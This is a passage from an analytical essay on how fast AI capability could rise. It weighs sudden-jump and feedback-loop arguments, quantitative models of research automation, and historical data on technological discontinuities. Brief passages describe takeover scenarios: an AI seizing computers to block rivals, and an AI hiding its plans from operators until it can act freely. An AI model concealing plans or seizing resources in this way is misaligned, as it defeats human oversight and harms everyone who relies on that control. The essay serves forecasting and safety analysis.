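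If Byrnes is right about the algorithm, an AI with an equivalent one would have broad capabilities, because it would not need a separate research project for every skill. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, using the same brain as for everything else. Byrnes expects the AI to learn robotics, chemistry or business in the same way. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency at first, spend a day reading and experimenting, and then understand it better than any human expert.

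The jump follows from how little work he thinks would remain once the algorithm did anything impressive. He guesses that between 0 and 30 person-years of research would separate that moment from superintelligence. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes gives several reasons for his low figure:

- Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human-level understanding without that help, and whatever let it get that far should also carry it further. His analogy is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.
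- Once the system worked, developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, copy it and combine what the copies had learned.
- Neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. Anyone who understood the main principle could use them to fill the gaps.

Byrnes expects the step to take two years at most, and he does not rule out a single training run that passes both milestones within the same week. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance would be so low that progress would be fast without any increase in effort. Byrnes says the critical part would already be over by the time the AI could improve itself.

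The third premise concerns hardware. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system and even train it from scratch. He expects training to need about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. One reader gave a higher estimate, 3 × 10²³ operations, for the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. That much computation would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. A university group could afford either amount, and neither would require a conspicuous new data centre.

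Outsiders would also have little reason to pay attention. An immature version of the new system could do nothing that language models didn't already do better and more cheaply, so it would attract few customers or investors. Byrnes compares it to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that most people ignore, though it has enthusiastic supporters and a few commercial uses. As language models improve, a rival approach has to get closer to superintelligence before anyone notices it.

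But obscurity differs from the secrecy in Hanson's argument. Byrnes expects the researchers to publish their early models and code, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups could build the finished system once they knew how. Cheap hardware therefore makes surprise more likely but a lasting monopoly less likely. One project could still win if its system became superhuman before others had copied it, then seized computers and blocked its rivals. A lead of a few weeks might be enough, so the secret would not have to last long.

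In Byrnes's scenario, secrecy has almost the opposite effect from in Hanson's. Takeoff would speed up further if word got out, because more people would work on the algorithm. A team could slow down for safety tests only if it was far ahead and had kept its methods secret, and Byrnes thinks even such a team would gain months at best.

### Is there room for a much better algorithm?

Several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, perform about as well as it does. A critic in the comments on Byrnes's post named RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and Based. He concluded that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale, meaning more data and computing power. Another reader replied that the bottleneck might come from the overall approach. This is a fair reply, because all four learn mainly by predicting text, so their similar performance is little evidence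 about a system that learns in some other way. Byrnes cites a 2020 comparison in which transformers and an older design, the LSTM, improved along different curves as they grew.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives some experimental support to the critic's argument about scale. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each had contributed, and found that together they cut the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

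According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the progress came from innovations that save more compute as models grow. The main ones were the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better way of balancing model size against the amount of training data.

These results support the critic in one respect, because an idea that helps mainly with enormous computing power is of little use to a project in a basement. But two large ideas achieved far more than the many small ones, which fits Byrnes's picture of progress better than Hanson's. Even so, the transformer's full benefit took years to arrive, growing as companies bought more chips. A brain-like algorithm could avoid that delay only if it worked well on hardware that people already had.

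The guess about the graphics card is therefore important, but Byrnes defends it less than any other premise in the post. One reader pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. The comparison is crude, since an artificial system might need far fewer connections. But if the requirement were closer to the reader's figure, the first such system would be more likely to appear in a large company's data centre.

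### Is there so little work left to do?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the claim that a simple algorithm would need little further research. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet reaching their present performance still took years of work.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, took up this objection. He estimated that, apart from the transformer and well-chosen settings for it, better learning algorithms had improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. Much of the rest came from better data and from engineering that must be redone whenever the hardware changes. For example, the small model nanochat costs about $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes tentatively divides this 600-fold saving as follows.

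| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for particular hardware | 2.5 |

He concludes that researchers get close to the limits of a method soon after they find it. A brain-like system would not depend on collections of human text, so he thinks the largest item in the table would hardly apply to it.

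One commenter replied with a long list of newer techniques that Gundlach's team had not tested, and another warned that experiments on small models could miss much of the benefit. Byrnes calls the history of language models fairly weak evidence either way. That seems right, because the breakdown is a rough guess and the next algorithm may develop differently.

Other readers argued that natural selection keeps only changes that help at once, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful alone. Researchers might have to discover twenty such parts, and each discovery would make AI somewhat better. Byrnes replied that a system with half the parts would not be impressive, because it would do only things that language models could already do. A third reader offered an analogy that supports Byrnes. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working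 machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

The AlphaZero comparison supports Byrnes's argument less well. Greenblatt noted that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He also estimated that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best humans. Byrnes answered that language models correspond to the earlier Go programs, and the new algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that, in that case, language models should automate a substantial part of human work before the new algorithm arrives, and the new system should need vast computing resources. Byrnes's scenario is very different from that.

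Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He assumed that the team had less computing power than 32 leading data-centre chips, that no better-equipped group had already built powerful AI, and that others were not deliberately holding back. He thought a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress was more likely, with about a 10% chance before AI can fully automate AI research and 20% at any point before vastly superhuman AI.

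### What the view predicts before takeoff

The fast-takeoff view is compatible with very different levels of economic impact from general AI before a sudden takeoff. In *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, Christiano tried to work out how much impact the view allows and settled on somewhere between $10 million, which would fit a project run by ten people in a basement, and $10 trillion. Such a wide range makes the prediction very hard to refute.

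Before superintelligence, Byrnes expects better chips and cheap language models that people take for granted, but none of the explosive growth that Christiano expects. He thinks the new kind of AI would probably never reach the market in a weaker form. In 2025 he guessed that it would arrive in 5 to 25 years. His riskiest prediction is that language models will never be able to start a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

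Greenblatt counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence against the sudden view, because only the gradual view predicted it. He thinks it should shift the odds against the sudden view by a factor of about two. Someone who gave the sudden view a 50% chance would lower it to 33%, and someone at 90% would go down to about 82%. Byrnes can reply that investors are paying for language models, which he never expected to lead to superintelligence.

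Byrnes (2026) also argues, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, that language models still owe most of their abilities to human writing, despite their recent progress. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives rewards for correct solutions, makes them much more useful but adds comparatively little information. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go within hours or days of starting to train, and he sees nothing comparable in language models. When a language model proves an open conjecture, mathematicians can usually follow the proof with concepts they already have or can learn from existing textbooks.

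This is a demanding standard, since most human mathematicians also work with existing concepts, and AI has solved harder problems since he wrote. Byrnes still believes that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will. But he admits he finds it tricky to say which real-world tasks language models will therefore be unable to do, and until he can, even spectacular progress will do little to test his view.

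Byrnes is right that progress in language models can't show that no better algorithm exists, but it does affect who is likely to find one. If language models come to do much of AI research, the companies that run them will have the best chance of discovering the new algorithm and the most computing power to exploit it. Byrnes doubts that the models will become more than helpful research tools, and he says he isn't sure he would care if they did, because he is concerned with what follows the discovery. It would matter a great deal for Hanson's requirements, though. The advance could still be sudden and broad, but it would no longer be obscure, because it would happen inside companies that rivals and governments already watch closely.

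## The argument that takeoff can be fast without a jump

Byrnes's case for a fast takeoff requires a jump because he thinks today's language models will never lead to superintelligence. Many others who expect a fast takeoff think these models could, and they see no need for a hidden discovery. They expect recursive self-improvement to speed up progress through a long series of modest steps. Takeoff could then be over in a year or two even if Hanson is right that innovation nearly always comes in small pieces.

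### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues against a jump on the grounds that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a cruder version of almost anything is easier to make. He argues that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as its successor. He thinks the history of technology supports him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. For the same reason, he expects an AI that improves itself slowly to come before one that improves itself quickly.

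Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 dispute was over the second step. Besides the Chicago reactor, Yudkowsky gave several counterexamples. An AI that can hide 95% of its plans from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because it expects them to catch it, while one that can hide everything is free to act. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if testing and approval take most of the time. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

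In these examples the threshold comes from the operators, the regulator or the market rather than the technology. AI research has fewer such thresholds. A company can use a slightly better programming assistant as soon as it is ready, and an assistant that handles half of the routine experiments saves about half as much time as one that handles them all. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for the speed of AI progress than for when an AI could seize power.

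The two also disagreed about what the step from apes to humans implies for AI. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful at science or engineering, so this ability could change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects it to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that this shows only that AI might follow a different path, and that developers could still come across a small change with equally broad effects.

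According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still sees about a one-in-three chance of a takeoff that is fast by his own test of economic doublings.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, turned the gradual view into a quantitative model. In his model, takeoff begins when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could do all of them. He counted the tasks AI could do, whether or not anyone used it for them.

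The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in a training run, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Crossing that gap takes almost six years if effective compute grows fivefold each year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold. Davidson thought growth during takeoff would probably exceed the lower rate and could reach the higher one, because investment would surge and AI would do part of the research.

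*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an explanation of this model for general readers, describes how early systems such as the programming model Codex speed up AI research a little, while near-human systems could later do the vast majority of it. Davidson guessed that by the start of the modeled takeoff, AI would have automated 20 to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and made progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, automation shortened the whole takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

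He gave these probabilities, assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100. In the last column, he assumed that training such a system takes about 100,000 times less computation than his central estimate.

| Length of takeoff | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only | Whole economy, if training takes far less computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – | – |
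| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks shorter when measured across the whole economy than within AI research because Davidson expected AI companies to automate their own work first. By the time AI could do a fifth of the world's tasks, the feedback from automating AI research would already be well under way.

Even assuming that progress has no sudden kinks, Davidson gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff of under a year and about 60% to one of under five years. So in his view a jump makes a very short takeoff more likely but isn't necessary for one. He called his figures far from robust, and the gap of 10,000 was largely a judgement. He noted, for example, that a tenfold increase in training computation might be enough if the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains is any guide.

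Davidson later set aside hardware growth and asked whether better software alone could sustain the acceleration, a scenario researchers call a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth argued from past data that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

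### When each doubling is shorter than the last

AI capability can rise quickly in calendar time even if it rises smoothly with inputs such as computing power and research effort. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety work. They assume no large jumps in general capability as long as those inputs grow gradually. But they set no limit on how fast capability might rise in calendar time, because AI could greatly increase the amount of research done each month.

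A short calculation shows when that happens. Software efficiency here means the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose it is proportional to the total research ever done, raised to the power r. Doubling efficiency then requires doubling the total research if r is 1, and quadrupling it if r is 0.5.

In general, efficiency doubles when total research grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier. Therefore:

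length of a doubling / length of the one before = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, the ratio is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table gives an example in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 87 months | 208 months |
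| 1 | 1.00 | 60 months | 60 months |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 55 months | 44 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 48 months | 27 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 34 months | 6 months |

If r is 2, efficiency grows 32-fold in just under three years and another 32-fold in the following six months. Growth speeds up only because research accumulates faster. Each extra unit of research has the same kind of effect as before, and no single discovery accounts for the speedup.

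An outsider who checked once a year would still be startled. Efficiency doubles in the first year, is about 6 times its starting level after two years, and about 68 times after three. The third year alone brings about as much progress as three and a half years at the first year's pace. On Grace's measure of discontinuity, this could look like a jump to someone who extrapolated the early trend, but not to someone who plotted efficiency against total research.

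The table also shows that crossing the threshold does not guarantee a fast takeoff. With r at 1.07, the doublings speed up, but ten of them together take more than eight years. The speed of takeoff depends on how far r is above 1, how long the first doubling takes, and how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence.

### The warning of September 2026

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, warned of this feedback in September 2026 with a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost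 at once, whereas new chips take years of construction and manufacturing.

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, one company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if the AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Once research is fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make that workforce 100 times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

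One argument that a larger workforce should matter is that progress would probably slow dramatically if the companies had a tenth as many researchers. But losing researchers could slow progress more than adding them would speed it up, because the first thousand can take the most promising projects, while the second million may duplicate one another's work.

Their more direct evidence comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three fields of AI research to estimate r and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

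AI companies already report faster research, but the authors judge that the gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are likely approaching it. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that they consider an explosion far from certain. They mainly asked for governments to get better information from inside the companies, since outsiders cannot measure most of the quantities that matter.

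### Capability and efficiency must both improve

The simplest models, which use a single number, r, implicitly assume that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this is implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, which is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

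If AI can do only half of the tasks, people still have to do the rest, and their pace limits the whole project even if efficiency improves without limit. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one kind of research can make up for another, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks raises total research capacity about sixfold, and then growth stops.

Now suppose AI learns to do more and more tasks but becomes no more efficient. A fixed stock of chips has to cover all of them, so each task gets less AI labour. Ideas keep getting harder to find while the number of AI researchers stays the same, so progress slows. An explosion needs both kinds of improvement to be fast enough, and extra speed in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other.

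Tadepalli estimates a separate r for each from recent data. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has increased about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The model uses logarithmic rates, so r is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, which is barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. His formula is:

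capability returns = (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × g)

Here h is the growth rate of the time horizon (1.93), and s is the share of that growth that comes from better software rather than more computing power (0.46). The number k (1.31) describes how quickly long tasks become rare, σ (0.61) measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and g is the growth of research effort (0.86). The result is about 3.45, far above the threshold.

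These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from ranges he considered plausible. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Capability alone was sufficient in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from a period when people did most of the research.

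The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. No combination produced an explosion when this rate was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85% did when it was in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ more than tenfold. The highest is based on the falling price of running models that score equally well on graduate-level science questions, and would put the efficiency returns at about 1.4. The lowest comes from experiments by Gundlach's team, includes only improvements that help small models as much as large ones, and would put the returns at about 0.1, too low for any explosion.

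The capability estimate is less secure than it looks, because Tadepalli has to assume that the pattern in the METR tasks extends to research projects that last for months. Only 15 of the tasks used to estimate k took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5.

His central estimate is also well below the upper end of the range that Chan and colleagues cite. An efficiency return of 1.07 would make the acceleration self-sustaining but slow. Years of progress in a few weeks would require a higher value, or a very large increase in the research workforce at the moment of full automation. Tadepalli's model can't represent full automation, because it always leaves some tasks for people. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient, so it may understate what such an AI could do.

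### What could slow the feedback

Researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli's model leaves the experiments out. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power in AI companies, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. If all research computing counts equally, labour is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2.58. Anything above 1 means that extra researchers can largely make up for scarce chips. If only the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models counts, the elasticity is close to zero, and extra researchers add almost nothing without more chips.

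The main question is whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and that more research might make this more accurate. But some ideas work only at large scale, and the companies have not published the data that would settle the question.

A limit on computing power can also end an explosion without preventing a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which computing power is fixed and the supply of AI researchers grows without limit. The pace of progress levels off at about 32 times its starting value, so a decade of progress at the starting pace would take less than four months. But this ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which is about 0.83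 in the example. At 0.61, with the same equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling falls to about 3, and the decade of progress takes more than three years.

Large numbers of AI researchers also need to work together. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results as a technology. In the past, this ability usually improved fast enough to keep up with the number of researchers. If that number grew a thousandfold in a year, it might fall behind. Extra AI researchers would then add less, even if each one were excellent.

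The time that each turn of the loop takes also matters. With r at 2, the formula for doublings predicts infinitely many within 41 months, which is impossible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces such results to the assumption that improvements take effect continuously. But a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that growth can't become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If cycles have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into a year.

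Growth can still be faster than exponential under this limit, because each cycle can bring a larger gain than the one before. Training runs at leading companies can take three months or more. If progress speeds up but training runs do not get shorter, Ord expects larger jumps in capability from one model release to the next. The sudden gains in Hanson's first requirement would then be a result of the feedback rather than what started it.

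Companies can shorten the wait for a more capable model by repeatedly improving an existing one instead of training a new one from scratch, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. It is unknown how much either approach can shorten the wait.

Outside computing, experiments are often slower still. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence helps a scientist choose what to test but does not make the test itself any faster. In his model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction q of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is:

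b + (1 − b) × q

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with b = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time and one with b = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time, so the better agent is less than five times as fast. Even if productive hypotheses are extremely rare, its advantage can't exceed 0.9 / 0.1, or ninefold. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed about 9 units of time to find everything in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long.

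The ninefold limit follows partly from how Luuk defines intelligence, since b can never exceed 1 and his agent only chooses among hypotheses already available. A superintelligence might also think of better hypotheses, design quicker tests or run thousands of them in parallel. More importantly, Luuk is arguing against takeoffs that last between minutes and a couple of weeks, and he grants that the obstacle is weaker in purely digital work. Writing software and training models are both digital work. His argument gives good reason to doubt that a new AI could invent advanced nanotechnology in an afternoon, but much less reason to doubt that AI research could speed up greatly over a year.

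The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the growth assumptions more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that a prediction of such extraordinary growth needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given. His reasons are that ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. The calculations above already allow for the first, because r measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The third is harder to answer, because a thousandfold gain in efficiency gives a company a thousand times as many AI researchers, but not researchers who are a thousand times as intelligent. Ord agrees that most current models describe an explosion of labour and leave out gains in intelligence. He regards them as a lower limit, since AI researchers could also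 work on making their successors smarter whenever that was the better investment.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new technology and adapt to it. This is a strong objection to forecasts of sudden economic growth, but it matters less for what an AI company can do with AI internally, where the people who build the tools also decide how to use them. Davidson had allowed for slow adoption in 2023. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but thought that putting it to work on nearly all of them would take about ten.

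These objections show that feedback might be too weak to produce a fast takeoff, or might run out early, but not that a fast takeoff requires a jump. If they are right, takeoff will most likely be slower, unless a discovery like the one Byrnes expects gets around the bottlenecks.

### What is left of Hanson's requirements

Takeoff by this route can be fast without a jump, and without a single advance that improves many abilities at once. AI does have to take over more and more kinds of research task, as Tadepalli's capability condition requires, but it can gain the ability to program, design experiments and choose research directions one at a time, through separate advances. Takeoff can also be fast without secrecy, because if every company published its methods, all of them could speed up together, perhaps faster than any would alone.

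An AI that excelled only at AI research would not control an army or an economy, so for one project to dominate, its AI's abilities would eventually have to extend much further. Extending them may take longer than the AI research itself. Chan and colleagues note that models in mathematics and programming can learn from fast, automatic checks of their answers, while fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

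Rivals would also have to fall behind and stay behind. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the September warning, says that an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, because a few months' lead is worth more when progress is faster. But a rival that can copy the leader's methods and has enough chips will speed up too. The leader could hold it back by keeping those methods secret, which is Hanson's third requirement, or by controlling far more computing power, which would not require secrecy.

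## How often technologies have jumped

A takeoff can be fast without a jump, but a jump would shorten it and give whoever made it a lead. Hanson's case that jumps are rare relied largely on citation counts, which are better evidence about ideas than about technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015–2020) examined technologies directly. It tracked 38 measures of progress, such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs, and looked for points where a measure suddenly moved far ahead of its earlier trend.

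### Measuring a jump in years

Suppose a technology scores 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new version scores 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so AI Impacts records a discontinuity of 95 years. It calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years.

The method subtracts the time that actually passed, so it counts only progress that arrives ahead of schedule. If progress stops for a century and one advance then makes up the whole shortfall, the method records no jump.

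The old trend is harder to determine. AI Impacts' researchers normally assumed a straight line or an exponential curve, according to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. When progress sped up, they usually waited for two fast steps in a row before treating the faster pace as a new trend. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier record. A large jump in a sparse or erratic record might fail this test.

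They found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, in 20 of the 38 trends. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these appeared in 12 trends. Ten events produced all 14, since a single event can break records on several measures.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
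| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Replacement telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
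| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps, and these jumps made up about 14% of the trend's total progress. So most progress came in smaller steps, as Hanson's locomotive example would suggest. But Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought. Although almost a third of these trends contained a large jump, Hanson can still be right that a given advance is very unlikely to be one.

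That third is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions from other people and searched online for images of abrupt graphs. Discover reported that they also offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because the team followed some trends for only part of their history and could have missed earlier or later jumps.

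### Why nuclear weapons and aircraft jumped

Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years using other reasonable trend lines.

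There is no clear sign that early nuclear weapons brought a similar leap in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. An extra early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 on average including the whole programme. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

Cost per ton also leaves out much of the military change. At ten tons per aircraft, a 20,000-ton explosion would have taken 2,000 bombers, but with an atomic bomb it took one. A measure that included the cost of aircraft and crews might well have jumped. Measuring AI progress poses the same problem, because the price of a unit of AI work could fall smoothly while some strategically important ability appears suddenly.

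Yudkowsky used the nuclear chain reaction to show how crossing a threshold can produce a jump. AI Impacts thinks the jump to nuclear weapons was so large mainly because of the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Timing also mattered. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists had generally thought such weapons impossible a few years earlier. The United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised they were feasible, so, in the view of AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the bomb was already worth building when the discovery came. Nobody had spent decades making slightly worse ones. Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would be a similar discovery, since the hardware and buyers for it would already exist.

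The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic caused a sudden jump in the record for crossing speed because aircraft had been getting faster for years before they could fly that far. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. An ocean crossing at that speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but the aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft gradually gained both speed and range over the next sixteen years, but their speed had no effect on the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the best liner.

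Missiles could not raise the speed record gradually, because an unpowered projectile has to start out at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft of the time. Grace points out that an observer who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

AI could have a similar threshold. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the argument that a machine must be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person. On this argument, the machine will by then be far better than people at some parts, and those abilities will seem to arrive suddenly. But according to the page, this should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. New technology can also usually help people before it replaces them. This answer applies quite well to AI research, because a system that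 can do only part of the work is already useful there.

### One ship, five answers

When the Great Eastern was launched in 1858, it was about six times as large by volume as any other ship. The size of this jump depends heavily on how it is measured.

| Measure | Comparison | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo capacity | Exponential trend | 416 |
| Weight | Exponential trend | 407 |
| Length | Date at which another ship surpassed it | 41 |
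| Weight | Hyperbolic trend | 13 |
| Cargo capacity | Hyperbolic trend | 11 |

The figure for length comes from *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent investigation by the forecaster Nuño Sempere. The other figures come from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, which used British warships to estimate the earlier trend because records covering all ships were incomplete.

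A hyperbola rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a definite date. The hyperbola that best fitted the cargo capacity of warships reached infinity in about 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most about eleven years ahead of the trend, whatever its size. Warships had eleven jumps of more than ten years in cargo capacity when measured against an exponential trend, but none when measured against the hyperbola.

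The hyperbola fitted the past well but then failed, since nobody built a ship longer than the Great Eastern for about forty years. Part of the reason may be that Brunel built a ship nobody needed, as it lost money for years and never filled its cargo holds.

This affects how reassuring a claim that AI progress is continuous should be. Growth models in which each doubling takes less time than the last have much the same shape as the ship hyperbola. Someone who expects AI to follow such a curve would count almost nothing as a jump, even if AI went from human level to superintelligence in a year.

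The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. In Sempere's analysis of the fastest journeys around the world, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was 1 year ahead of the trend on a linear scale, which counts every hour saved equally, but 27.5 years ahead on a logarithmic scale, which counts every halving of the time equally. Neither scale is simply wrong, though the linear trend would eventually have predicted journeys of negative length.

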